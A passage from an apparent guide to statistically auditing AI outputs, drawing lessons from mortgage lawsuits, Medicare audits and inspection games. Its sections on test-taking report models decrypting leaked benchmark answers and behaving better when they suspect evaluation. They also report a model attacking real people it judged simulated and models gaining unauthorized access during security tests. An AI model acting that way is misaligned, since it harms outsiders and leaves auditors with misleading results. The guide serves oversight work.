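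There is little direct evidence on how common this is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used one model family for every agent and every judge, so it could not separate the faults of AI judges in general from the faults of that family. Most of its reference labels for code quality also came from a model, and human experts scored only 15 of 54 cases. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that relying on a single judge skews results towards that judge's style of language.

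Fiedler's biology results allow a rough check, because one of the judges, Gemma 4 31B, belongs to the same family as Gemma 3. It was much worse at grading Gemma 3's outputs than Qwen's, with a J of 0.18 against 0.53. But Mistral Large showed almost as big a gap, so Gemma 3's mistakes may simply have been harder to spot.

A random sample read by human reviewers can in principle correct for the judge's blind spots, but when defects are rare, it contains too few to measure the judge's sensitivity precisely. At a defect rate of 0.1%, reviewers who read 10,000 outputs will find about ten defects. If the judge caught five of them, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. The auditor can learn more by running the judge on confirmed defects from sources that don't depend on it, such as user complaints and incident reports. These defects aren't a random sample, so the share the judge catches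 isn't a fair estimate of its sensitivity. But if it passes 30 of 40 confirmed drug errors, the auditor knows not to trust it on drug advice and can send those answers to a pharmacist.

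## Guarding against selection by the audited party

A company under audit has a motive to make its outputs look safer than they are, and random selection is a strong defense against this. Suppose a company holds 10,000 outputs from last month, 200 of them defective, and knows that an auditor will read 400 but not which ones. However the company orders the list, a random sample will contain eight defects on average and has less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing none. The randomness comes entirely from the auditor's draw, so the company's intentions don't affect these figures. If the auditor always read the first 400 outputs of the month, the company could take special care with those and pass every time.

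This guarantee covers only outputs that already exist when the auditor draws the sample. If the company ran an expensive safety filter throughout October because it expected an audit, October's outputs were safer and the sample will correctly reflect that, but the auditor would be wrong to apply October's rate to November.

The guarantee fails if the company can affect what goes on the list, learn early which outputs are in the sample, run a system that behaves differently when it is being observed, or influence the reviewers' verdicts.

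### Who supplies the list

The mortgage market relied heavily on lists that the sellers wrote. The Federal Housing Finance Agency filed 16 suits together over such lists, and 15 of them settled for more than $20 billion. The other suit, against the Japanese bank Nomura and the British bank RBS, concerned seven securities that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought. It went to trial, and the judge ordered the banks to refund about $806 million. The Second Circuit upheld the award in *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc.* (2017).

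*Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc.* (Cote, 2015) describes how a lender selling a pool of loans supplied a "loan tape", a spreadsheet with 50 to 80 facts about each loan. The credit rating agencies fed the tapes into their models. They had no access to the loan files and did nothing to verify the data, so a false income or house value on the tape went into the rating. To find such errors, the agencies needed the loan files, because a random sample of rows from the tape would only have repeated the lender's claims.

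In MBIA's suit against Credit Suisse, lenders had paid the bank for defective loans, and the bank still put those loans in the trust. A random sample would count such loans correctly on average, but the payment records would identify each one and show that the bank knew it was defective. An auditor should therefore ask for records like these as well as draw a sample.

A list can also be incomplete without any tampering. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluation group, Anthropic came across a set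 that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This wider search is much better evidence than the first, though the company's own tools excluded 98% of the transcripts and its own model reviewed the rest. Having an outside auditor read a random sample of the 472 million excluded transcripts would add little. Even if 3,000 sampled transcripts were all clean, by the rule of three there could still be up to about 470,000 bad ones in the excluded set. For incidents this rare, it helps more to have an outsider ask for the files and notice what is missing, which is roughly what happened here by accident.

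An auditor can detect later edits to a company's logs by requiring the company to publish a *hash* of each day's log. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Months later, the auditor recalculates the hash from the log and checks that it matches the published one. A match proves that the log has not changed since the company published the hash, but not that the log was complete to begin with. To check completeness, the auditor needs a count from another source, such as customers' bills. If customers paid for ten million responses and the log holds 9.9 million, 1% are missing, and the auditor should report the worst-case bounds for missing items.

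### Samples that banks took for themselves

Banks also sampled loans before they bought them. Nomura and RBS argued that their checks amounted to reasonable care, a defense under securities law, but Cote rejected this argument before trial.

The best public figures on such checks come from Clayton, a firm that reviewed loans for Nomura and many other banks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, published them in its 2011 report. Clayton reviewed about 911,000 loans between January 2006 and June 2007 and found that 28% failed the lenders' guidelines without any redeeming feature. The banks waived 39% of these failures and bought the loans anyway. Vicki Beal, a Clayton vice president, told the Commission that clients hired the firm to check whether loans met the lender's guidelines, partly so that they could negotiate a better price for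 the pool, and not to judge whether a loan was good or bad.

The waivers drew most of the attention, but the loans that nobody reviewed mattered more. Suppose a bank considers a pool of 10,000 loans and has Clayton review a random 1,000, with the same failure and waiver rates:

| | Loans | Defective |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, failed and removed | 171 | 171 |
| Reviewed, failed and waived in | 109 | 109 |
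| Reviewed and passed | 720 | 0 |
| Never reviewed | 9,000 | about 2,520 |

The bank ends up with 9,829 loans, of which 26.7% are defective. Its review lowered the defect rate by just over one percentage point, and the rate would still have been 25.9% if the bank had waived nothing. The sample indicated that more than a quarter of the unread loans were probably bad. A bank that neither read more of them nor refused the pool was treating an estimate for the whole pool as if it were a list of the bad loans. A buyer under the military standard would at least have switched to tightened inspection.

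The table assumes random samples, but banks often had good reason to send Clayton the loans that looked riskiest. If they did, the rate among the unread loans was probably below 28%, and nobody can say by how much. An *adverse sample*, made up of items picked because they looked risky, has this weakness.

Adverse samples are still useful. They find more defects per hour than random samples do, so they suit a bank that wants to send bad loans back. Like any set of confirmed cases, they also set a minimum for the defect rate. If an auditor reads the 500 riskiest-looking loans in a pool of 10,000 and finds 300 defective, at least 3% of the pool is defective. But any number of the other 9,500 could be defective too, so the adverse sample alone shows only that the rate is between 3% and 98%.

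A small random sample of the remainder closes most of that gap. Suppose the auditor draws 400 of the 9,500 and finds 20 defective, or 5%. That implies about 475 defects in the remainder. The adverse sample is now a stratum that the auditor has read in full, so its 300 defects are added directly, for a total of about 775, or 7.75% of the pool.

An audited company can misuse an adverse sample by dismissing a bad result because the auditor "only looked at the worst cases". That is a fair objection to a claim about the overall defect rate, but it doesn't address the 300 defects. The company can also present its own review of risky items as proof that it has checked everything.

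### Learning the questions in advance

When an auditor tests a model with a fixed set of questions, the company or the model may already know them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) gives an example from BrowseComp, a test of how well a model finds obscure information on the web. The test's answers have leaked into research papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model taking the test can find them. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted its answers. A score that includes such cases partly measures how well the model can find the answer key.

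Companies can also choose which model the tester sees. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by user votes, and it ranked second. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the Llama 4 release.

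Testing many variants raises the best score even if no variant is better than the others. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that publishes only this score overstates the variant's quality without altering any votes. Scoring the chosen variant only on votes collected after it was chosen removes this bias. To avoid testing a specially tuned version, the auditor can open an ordinary customer account and test the version customers get.

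*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) examines whether an auditor can prevent manipulation by choosing questions carefully. The company answers the auditor's questions truthfully and may then change its model, as long as its answers to those questions stay the same. Yan and Zhang call an audit *manipulation-proof* if its estimate stays accurate for every model the company could switch to.

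This can work well if the model is simple, such as a rule that approves every applicant above some income. A few answers near the cutoff pin down the rule, and the company can't change it much without contradicting one of them. A large AI model isn't restricted in this way. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* that if a model can fit any data, no way of choosing the questions does better than picking them at random.

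Even if the auditor chooses 1,000 questions at random, the company can later change the model in a way that keeps its answers to those questions and alters the rest. The auditor then can't use the 1,000 answers to estimate the new model's defect rate. A sample of past outputs avoids this problem, because the company can't go back and give its customers different answers. To check a promise about future outputs, the auditor has to keep sampling.

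The company should also have no influence over the draw itself. Colorado's election audits use a good procedure for this. Counties first commit to a record of their ballots. State officials then roll twenty ten-sided dice at a public meeting and use the digits to seed the program that picks ballots for checking, so neither side can choose a convenient seed.

An AI auditor can roll dice in public to seed the program that picks the sample, once the company has published the hash of its log. If the roll came first, the company could work out which positions the program would pick and put clean outputs there. The hashed log has to contain the full text of each output, not only its number and date, because otherwise the company could change the selected outputs after the roll. This method does not detect outputs missing from the log.

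### Systems that recognize a test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers first noticed the gap by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but an AI model can learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it.

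Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December, concluded that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news account of the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

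That 96% doesn't show that the model behaved differently in any run, since a person can wonder whether a caller is a mystery shopper and still give the same answer. Anthropic's assessment in November came closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal state examined transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. The evidence connected this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

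The size of the effect matters because it biases the defect rate directly. If the model suspects a test in a share a of the auditor's test conversations, then

measured rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers in 2% of the conversations it classifies as real and 0.2% of those it classifies as likely tests. If it classifies 90% of the auditor's test conversations as likely tests, the auditor will measure a rate of 0.38%, less than a fifth of the 2% that most users face.

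The direct way to measure the effect is to change only what the model believes about the task. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tried this with a task designed to tempt models to cheat, adding in some runs a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial task with an unusually blunt hint. But an auditor who had run only the labeled version would have reported a rate almost five times too low for the newer model and about right for the older one, and so would have exaggerated the difference between them.

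Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, since a developer could otherwise use the artificial setting to excuse nearly any failure in a test.

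A good result is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of the test. Both explanations could be partly right, and a test score can't separate them unless somebody varies whether the model believes it is being tested.

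Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes. In November the company still rated the risk from misalignment as "low", and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. That rating is a judgment based on many kinds of evidence, so no one can attach a confidence interval to it or treat it as a defect rate.

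For ordinary defects, the best protection is to sample real conversations instead of writing test prompts. The model wrote its answers to real users before the auditor selected them. If it sometimes treated a real conversation as a test, the sample still gives the right rate, because users received those answers too.

Auditors can't always rely on real traffic. None exists before release, and replaying old conversations helps only if the model can't distinguish the replay from real use. Real traffic also contains few of the dangerous situations that matter most, such as a chance to sabotage a power station, and auditors can't wait for these to occur before measuring how the model responds. They need artificial tests for such cases, and should report the findings as results under test conditions, along with any evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

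### Pressure on the people who judge

The loan trade also shows how verdicts can be biased even when no one tampers with the sample. A lender compares the size of a loan with the value of the house, which an appraiser estimates. Cote noted that by one rating agency's criteria, loans for 95% to 100% of a house's value were 4.5 times as likely to end in foreclosure as loans for less than 80%. A $190,000 loan on a house worth $200,000 is for 95% of its value, so it belongs in the riskier group. If the appraiser values the house at $240,000, the ratio falls to 79% and the loan appears to belong in the group below 80%.

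To get the number they wanted, some loan officers sent a job to several appraisers and promised it to the first who could reach a target value. In a national survey in late 2006, 90% of the appraisers who took part reported some uncomfortable pressure to adjust their valuations. Appraisers with complaints may have been the most likely to answer, but 11,000 appraisers also complained to Congress in a 2007 petition that lenders withheld work from those who refused to adjust their valuations and blacklisted honest appraisers. A code announced in 2008 barred lenders from direct, substantive contact with appraisers. It was in force only briefly, though one appraiser who testified for the banks thought it had improved loan officers' behavior.

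An AI company that chooses and pays its auditor, as Illinois law allows, has similar leverage. Removing the fee helps, but some dependence remains. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement. It relied on Anthropic for access to the model and for information, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR deserves credit for disclosing all this at the top of the page, but readers still can't tell what the company changed. An auditor in this position could publish its first draft beside the final one, or at least list the changes, with secrets redacted.

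The 2008 code suggests a stronger rule, that the company shouldn't know who reviews its outputs. An auditor with several clients can also mix their outputs together so that reviewers don't know which company each one came from, though a reviewer who uses a chatbot every day may still recognize its style. Someone also has to choose the auditor. A regulator could assign one at random from an approved list, but the firms on the list would still want other business from the industry.

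### How often to inspect

Some defects can't be judged later because the logs record too little about them, so an auditor may have to inspect the system while it runs. The audited company then has an incentive to behave well only during inspections. Game theorists study this as an *inspection game*.

Suppose an operator saves $20,000 for every week that it switches off an expensive safety check, and pays a penalty of $500,000 if an auditor inspects that week. Its gain or loss for the week is:

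| | Auditor inspects | Auditor stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Check on | $0 | $0 |
| Check off | −$480,000 | +$20,000 |

If the auditor inspects with probability p, switching the check off earns 20,000 − 500,000p on average. This is zero when p is 4%, so cheating is profitable only when p is below 4%.

The auditor has costs too. Suppose an inspection costs $30,000 and catching a violation prevents $300,000 of harm. If the auditor decides week by week whether to inspect, it will do so only when it thinks the chance of a violation is at least 10%. It would therefore never inspect an operator that always complied, and that operator would start to cheat. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior when the auditor inspects in 4% of weeks and the operator cheats in 10% of weeks. The auditor then loses an average of $30,000 a week in inspection costs and harm.

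If the penalty is raised to $1 million, the auditor needs to inspect in only 2% of weeks, but the operator still cheats in 10% of weeks because the rate of cheating depends on the auditor's costs, not on the penalty.

The auditor does far better by committing in advance to inspect in 5% of weeks, whatever it expects to find. Cheating then loses the operator $5,000 a week on average, so it complies. Inspections cost the auditor an average of $1,500 a week, a twentieth of its loss in the other arrangement. The commitment is hard to keep because every inspection of a compliant operator looks like a waste of $30,000, and a new manager will want to cut the budget. If a public dice roll decides each week whether to inspect, with a one in 20 chance of an inspection, it will be obvious when the auditor skips one.

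The operator must not learn in advance which weeks the auditor will inspect. If the operator learns of half the inspections in time to switch the check back on, the auditor has to inspect in nearly 8% of weeks to deter it. If the operator learns of all of them, no inspection rate below 100% works. Surprise inspections are hard to arrange when the auditor has to work on the company's premises and needs a badge and a login. Where the logs record enough to judge, the auditor can wait until the week has ended, decide at random whether to inspect it, and then inspect the committed log, which gives the operator no warning.

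These numbers also hold only if the auditor knows how much the operator gains by cheating. If the operator saves $100,000 a week instead of $20,000, the auditor has to inspect in more than 20% of weeks. And a startup that will go bankrupt without a successful launch may not be deterred by a penalty it could never pay.

The auditor can check whether an operator behaves better during inspections by comparing defect rates in logs from inspected and uninspected weeks. If the rates are 1% and 2%, about 2,300 outputs from each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they are 0.1% and 0.2%, it takes about 23,500 from each. The auditor should choose the inspected weeks at random, so that updates and holidays don't fall mainly in one group. With only two or three inspected weeks in a year, updates and holidays may still be unevenly split, and they could then explain a difference in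 defect rates.

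## Turning the sample result into a total, a payment or a verdict

Suppose the hospital's contract makes the chatbot vendor refund $10 for every wrong answer. An auditor draws 2,000 of a million answers at random and finds 40 wrong, or 2%. Extrapolation gives 20,000 wrong answers and a refund of $200,000. But the sample is consistent with a range of totals, and an invoice needs a single figure. At the lower end of the range the refund would be about $161,000, and at the upper end about $246,000. (These are one-sided 90% limits, so each has about a 10% chance of falling on the wrong side of the truth.)

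The $200,000 is the *point estimate*, the best single guess. Over many audits its errors roughly cancel out, but it is too high in about half of them, and in those the vendor pays for answers that were fine. If the hospital bills at the lower limit, the vendor overpays in only about one audit in ten, but the hospital usually collects less than it is owed. Billing at the upper limit does the reverse.

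Which figure to use depends on who should lose out when the evidence is weak, and statistics can't determine that. It is usually the side that has to prove its case.

### Medicare demands the lower limit

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, pays too many claims to check them all. When its auditors find a high level of error at a hospital or clinic, they can review a sample of claims and demand repayment for the rest by extrapolation. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, tells auditors in *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023) to demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90% interval in most situations. They may demand the point estimate instead if it is very precise and they have sound statistical reasons. CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2026), which took effect in June and mostly concerns suspending payments,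 did not revise this rule.

The usual formula for the demand is

demand = N × (average overpayment in the sample − 1.28 × s / √n)

where N is the number of claims on the list, n is the number reviewed and s is the standard deviation of the overpayments. Suppose a clinic submitted 100,000 claims, and the sampled overpayments average $20 with a standard deviation of $60:

| Claims reviewed | Point estimate | Demand at the lower limit |
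|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2 million | $1.23 million |
| 400 | $2 million | $1.62 million |
| 1,600 | $2 million | $1.81 million |

Reviewing 300 more claims raises the demand by about $385,000. This is the rule's best feature, because the auditor chooses the sample size and Medicare loses money if the sample is small. If the demand were based on the point estimate, an auditor could review 100 claims and still demand $2 million.

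If the clinic doesn't supply the records for a sampled claim, the auditor counts the claim as an improper payment. This assumes the worst about missing files, which seems fair when the clinic was supposed to keep them. Underpayments, however, count in the clinic's favor.

The lower limit can exceed the total Medicare paid. If every claim is improper and the sampled claims happen to be larger than average, multiplying their average by the number of claims gives too high a total. The auditor then has to reduce the demand to the amount paid.

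CMS concedes that the standard formulas can't guarantee 90% coverage in every case. For example, if all 100 sampled claims are improper and cost the same, the sample has no variation, so the formula subtracts nothing from the estimate, even though some of the unread claims may be fine.

A result's wording should make clear which figure it uses. HHS OIG's *Lehigh Valley Hospital Received At Least $17.8 Million in Medicare Overpayments* (2026), an audit by the health department's inspector general, presents its total as a minimum. The hospital complied with the billing rules on 62 of the 100 claims reviewed. The inspector general picked this hospital because it submitted many potentially high-risk claims, so the 38% error rate can't be extrapolated to other hospitals.

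### A safety claim needs the upper limit

Unlike Medicare, a developer who claims that a chatbot is safe enough benefits from a low estimate, so the claim should rest on the upper limit.

Suppose the contract allows up to 2% wrong answers, and a sample of 400 contains four, or 1%. That is half the allowed rate, but the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is 2.3%, so the developer hasn't shown that the chatbot complies. The one-sided lower bound is 0.34%, so the hospital hasn't shown a breach either. Reporting only that there is no evidence of a breach would be misleading, because there is also too little evidence of compliance. The contract should state whether the developer must prove compliance or the hospital must prove a breach.

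The contract should also fix the confidence level. At 90%, the upper limit for four defects in 400 is 1.99%, just low enough to pass. That is why the hospital's acceptance plan, with its 10% consumer's risk, allowed four defects but not five. A developer who can choose between 90% and 95% after seeing the result will choose 90%. If the contract requires 95%, the developer can plan a larger sample. Six defects in 600 is also a 1% rate, but its upper limit at 95% is just below 2%.

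### Why a wide range was enough in *Flagstar*

Assured had paid about $14.7 million in claims on one of Flagstar's trusts and $75.4 million on the other. Flagstar had reimbursed about $950,000 of this, and Rakoff awarded Assured the remaining $89.2 million.

Mason, Assured's damages expert, used a computer model to trace where the money would have gone if Flagstar had bought back the defective loans. The money would have repaid Assured in full, with more than $20 million left over in each trust. Assured could not recover more than it had paid, so a higher or somewhat lower defect rate would not have changed the award.

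A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a trust loses $100 million on bad loans, its own reserves absorb $40 million, and the insurer pays the other $60 million. Any money from the seller goes to the insurer first:

| Share of losses from defective loans | Seller should have paid in | Insurer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $90 million | $60 million |
| 75% | $75 million | $60 million |
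| 60% | $60 million | $60 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $50 million |

The *break-even rate* here is 60%, and any higher rate gives the same award. An interval from 62% to 90% therefore settles what the seller owes, even though it is very wide. An interval from 57% to 61% is one-seventh as wide but leaves the award in doubt, because it includes rates on both sides of 60%.

Spending more on sampling to narrow the interval would also have protected Assured only against an unlucky draw. The spare money in the trusts protected it against any moderate error in the rate, including mistakes by its lending expert and by Mason, who had wrongly counted the eleven loans as charged off.

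The weak point is that Rakoff accepted Mason's testimony about "a wide range of defect rates" without giving the ends of the range. With the break-even rate, a reader could check whether the award would still stand if a third of the expert's findings were rejected, as happened in MBIA's suit against Credit Suisse. Auditors should calculate this rate whenever a decision depends on a threshold, and publish it beside the interval.

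### ResCap and the price of one percentage point

Most payments don't have this kind of cushion. In the ResCap suits, every percentage point in the defect rate changed the bill.

Residential Funding Company (RFC) bought home loans from hundreds of lenders and sold them to trusts. It filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and the settlement gave the trusts a claim of about $7.1 billion. The newly created ResCap Liquidating Trust then sued the lenders for their shares of that claim.

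In 23 of these suits, each with more than 500 loans, RFC's statistician, Karl Snow, planned to draw 150 of the loans that had lost money or were expected to, plus 100 backups. He promised a margin of error of at most eight percentage points at 95% confidence, as the textbook formula gives: 1.96 × √(0.25 / 150) = 0.08. The lenders' lawyer accepted this arithmetic in court. In *In Re: RFC and ResCap Liquidating Trust Litigation*, the federal judge, Nelson (2015), then approved the method for estimating a defect rate but left open whether the rate could prove liability or damages.

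Three other judges in Nelson's district had turned down broader requests as premature. Nelson reasoned that re-underwriting 150 loans per lender was expensive, and that RFC would have to start again if the sample turned out too small. An AI auditor and a developer could likewise agree on the sample size and margin before the review and keep their other objections for later.

Nelson later ruled that ResCap could use samples to prove both liability and damages. The first lender to reach trial, Home Loan Center, lost in 2018, and the jury awarded $28.7 million, according to Bates White's *Residential mortgage loan work for ResCap Liquidating Trust*, a page from Snow's firm. By August 2019, only Primary Residential Mortgage (PRMI) was still fighting. The appeals judge, Loken (2023), in *ResCap Liquidating Trust v. Primary Residential Mortgage, Inc*, set out how Snow calculated its share of the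 trusts' settlement:

$35.7 million in losses × 50.9% from defective loans × 28% = $5.1 million

The losses came from 539 loans, the 50.9% came from a sample of 150 of them, and the 28% reflected the discount that RFC had obtained in the settlement. Snow added $401,000 for claims by bond insurers and subtracted $100,000 for statistical imprecision, which left $5.4 million. Nelson awarded that sum in 2020. The appeals court upheld it and sent back only the issue of interest after the judgment.

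One percentage point in the defect rate was worth about $100,000, so Snow's deduction covered an error of only one point. If the loans had been of equal size, the margin of error would have been about 6.8 points, or $680,000. It would have been below eight points because the 150 sampled loans were a large share of the 539. Medicare's rule would have deducted about $440,000. But PRMI offered no damages model, so Nelson had no competing figure to consider.

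The reviewer was Steven Butler, the same expert whose findings the judge had cut by a third in MBIA's suit. PRMI could not get a similar cut for most of its loans, because its later contract with RFC gave RFC "sole discretion" to decide whether PRMI had broken its promises. Loken enforced that clause, and a company that signs one like it gains little from hiring a second reviewer.

Still, Snow's method probably gave PRMI some protection against a harsh reviewer. Butler also judged 410 loans from all the lenders, and Snow used those verdicts to estimate that defective loans had caused $24 billion of RFC's losses. The 28% seems to be roughly the settlement divided by that $24 billion. If so, the errors cancel as long as Butler's verdicts overstated the defective losses by the same proportion in both samples. Cutting both loss estimates by a third, for example, would raise the 28% to 42% and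 leave PRMI's bill unchanged. PRMI would have overpaid only if Butler was harsher on its loans than on everyone else's.

The case was expensive even with sampling. Nelson awarded about $14.1 million in legal fees and costs, more than two and a half times the damages. She attributed the high amount partly to PRMI contesting points that had little effect on what it might owe.

### Twenty-one loan officers in *Duran*

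A California overtime case, *Duran v. U.S. Bank* (2014), had the opposite outcome. In that case, 260 bank employees who sold loans to small businesses said the bank had wrongly classified them as outside salespeople, who don't get overtime. The trial judge heard evidence about 21 of them, found that the bank had misclassified all 21, and concluded that it had misclassified the whole group. The 21 had worked an average of 11.87 hours of unpaid overtime a week. The judge extrapolated that average to the whole group and awarded about $15 million, or more than $57,000 per employee.

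The margin of error in *Duran* was 5.14 hours either way, or 43% of the average, so the true average could plausibly have been anywhere from 6.7 to 17 hours. In ResCap, even a margin of the full eight points would have been only 16% of the defect rate. California's Supreme Court threw out the judgment in *Duran*. It criticized the sample size and the margin of error, and objected that the trial judge had not let the bank present evidence about employees outside the sample. The court did not forbid sampling, but required any trial plan to let the defendant argue its defenses.

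Using Medicare's lower limit would have reduced the award to about $11 million, which addresses the wide margin of error. But it would not have corrected the finding that the bank had misclassified all 260 people. Even if all 21 people in the sample had been chosen at random, finding that all 21 were misclassified is consistent with the bank having classified up to 33 of the 260 correctly, and the bank never had the chance to identify any who were.

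### March's answers and April's

The loan cases all concerned loans that lenders had already made. An AI system's outputs for March are a closed population too, so a random sample of them supports a claim about March. But readers will take a present-tense claim like "This chatbot gets 1% of answers wrong" as a forecast.

A forecast can fail even if nobody touches the model. Suppose 10% of March's questions are medical and the chatbot gets 2% of those wrong, compared with 0.2% of all others. The overall rate is

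0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 0.2% = 0.38%

In April, a clinic starts sending its patients to the chatbot, and medical questions rise to 30% of the total. The defect rate nearly doubles, to 0.74%, although the model is no worse at answering either kind of question. March's confidence interval does not account for this change, however large the sample was.

An auditor who recorded separate defect rates for medical and other questions can reweight them when new users ask a different mix of questions. This works only if the chatbot's accuracy on each type of question stays the same, which is doubtful if the new users are a clinic's patients, who may ask harder medical questions than the public did. After a model update, the old rates are little more than a guess about the new version until someone samples its answers.

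### What repeated samples add

A single sample can't show how much the defect rate varies from month to month. Suppose an auditor reviews 2,000 random answers a month for six months and finds defect rates of 0.8%, 1.3%, 0.9%, 1.6%, 0.7% and 1.3%, an average of 1.1%.

If the months had equal traffic, pooling all 12,000 reviews gives a rate of 1.1% with a margin of 0.19 points. That is a good estimate for the half-year, but a poor forecast for month seven. The monthly rates have a standard deviation of 0.35 points, while chance in the draw would produce only about 0.23, so the true rate was probably moving. A forecast has to include that movement:

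forecast range = average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/m)

Here m is the number of months, s is the standard deviation of the monthly rates, and t is a multiplier that allows for the small number of months. For six months and 95% confidence, t is 2.57. The range for next month's sample is 1.1% plus or minus 0.98 percentage points, or about 0.1% to 2.1%, which is five times as wide as the interval for the past half-year.

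More reviews per month would narrow this range only a little, because the rate would still vary from month to month. Data from more months helps, as long as no major update comes between them.

Publishing 12 monthly intervals creates more chances for error, just as testing many subgroups does. A promise that the rate stayed below a limit in *every* month therefore needs a higher confidence level for each month than a promise about the yearly average.

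### A model statement of findings

The following statement is for an imaginary audit of a hospital group's chatbot. All its numbers are invented.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Population | The 8.2 million responses that version 7.2 of the chatbot sent to patients from 1 to 31 March (UTC), with that month's filters and standing instructions |
| Unit | One response, which reviewers read together with the conversation before it |
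| Standard | A response is defective if it could injure someone who followed it. The auditor fixed the full wording on 20 February |
| List | The operator's log. Billing records show that 1,640 responses (0.02%) are missing from it |
| Design | A simple random sample of 6,000. A public dice roll set the seed after the operator had published the log's hash |
| Exclusions | 12 test messages from staff, which the auditor replaced with the first 12 reserves |
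| Reviewers' agreement | Two clinicians judged every response separately. Both flagged 14, only the first flagged 9, only the second flagged 7, and both cleared 5,970. Kappa was 0.64 |
| Adjudication | A third clinician upheld the 14 shared findings and 4 of the 16 disputed ones, then reread 200 of the 5,970 cleared responses and found no defects |
| Result | 18 defects in 6,000, or 0.30%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.18% to 0.47%. This implies about 24,600 defective responses in March |
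| Decision | The contract allows 0.5%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.44%, or 0.46% if every missing response was defective. On the clinicians' verdicts, March's responses met the limit |
| Not claimed | Anything about April, another version or a particular patient, or that the clinicians caught every defect in the sample |

The final clause should stay, even though the third clinician found no missed defects. If the other two clinicians missed just two defects among the 5,970 responses they both cleared, the sample would contain 20 defects. The upper limit, with the missing responses counted as defective, would then rise to 0.504%, and the chatbot would fail. Rereading 200 responses has only about a 7% chance of finding either of those two defects, so with a result this close to failing, the third clinician should reread all 5,970.
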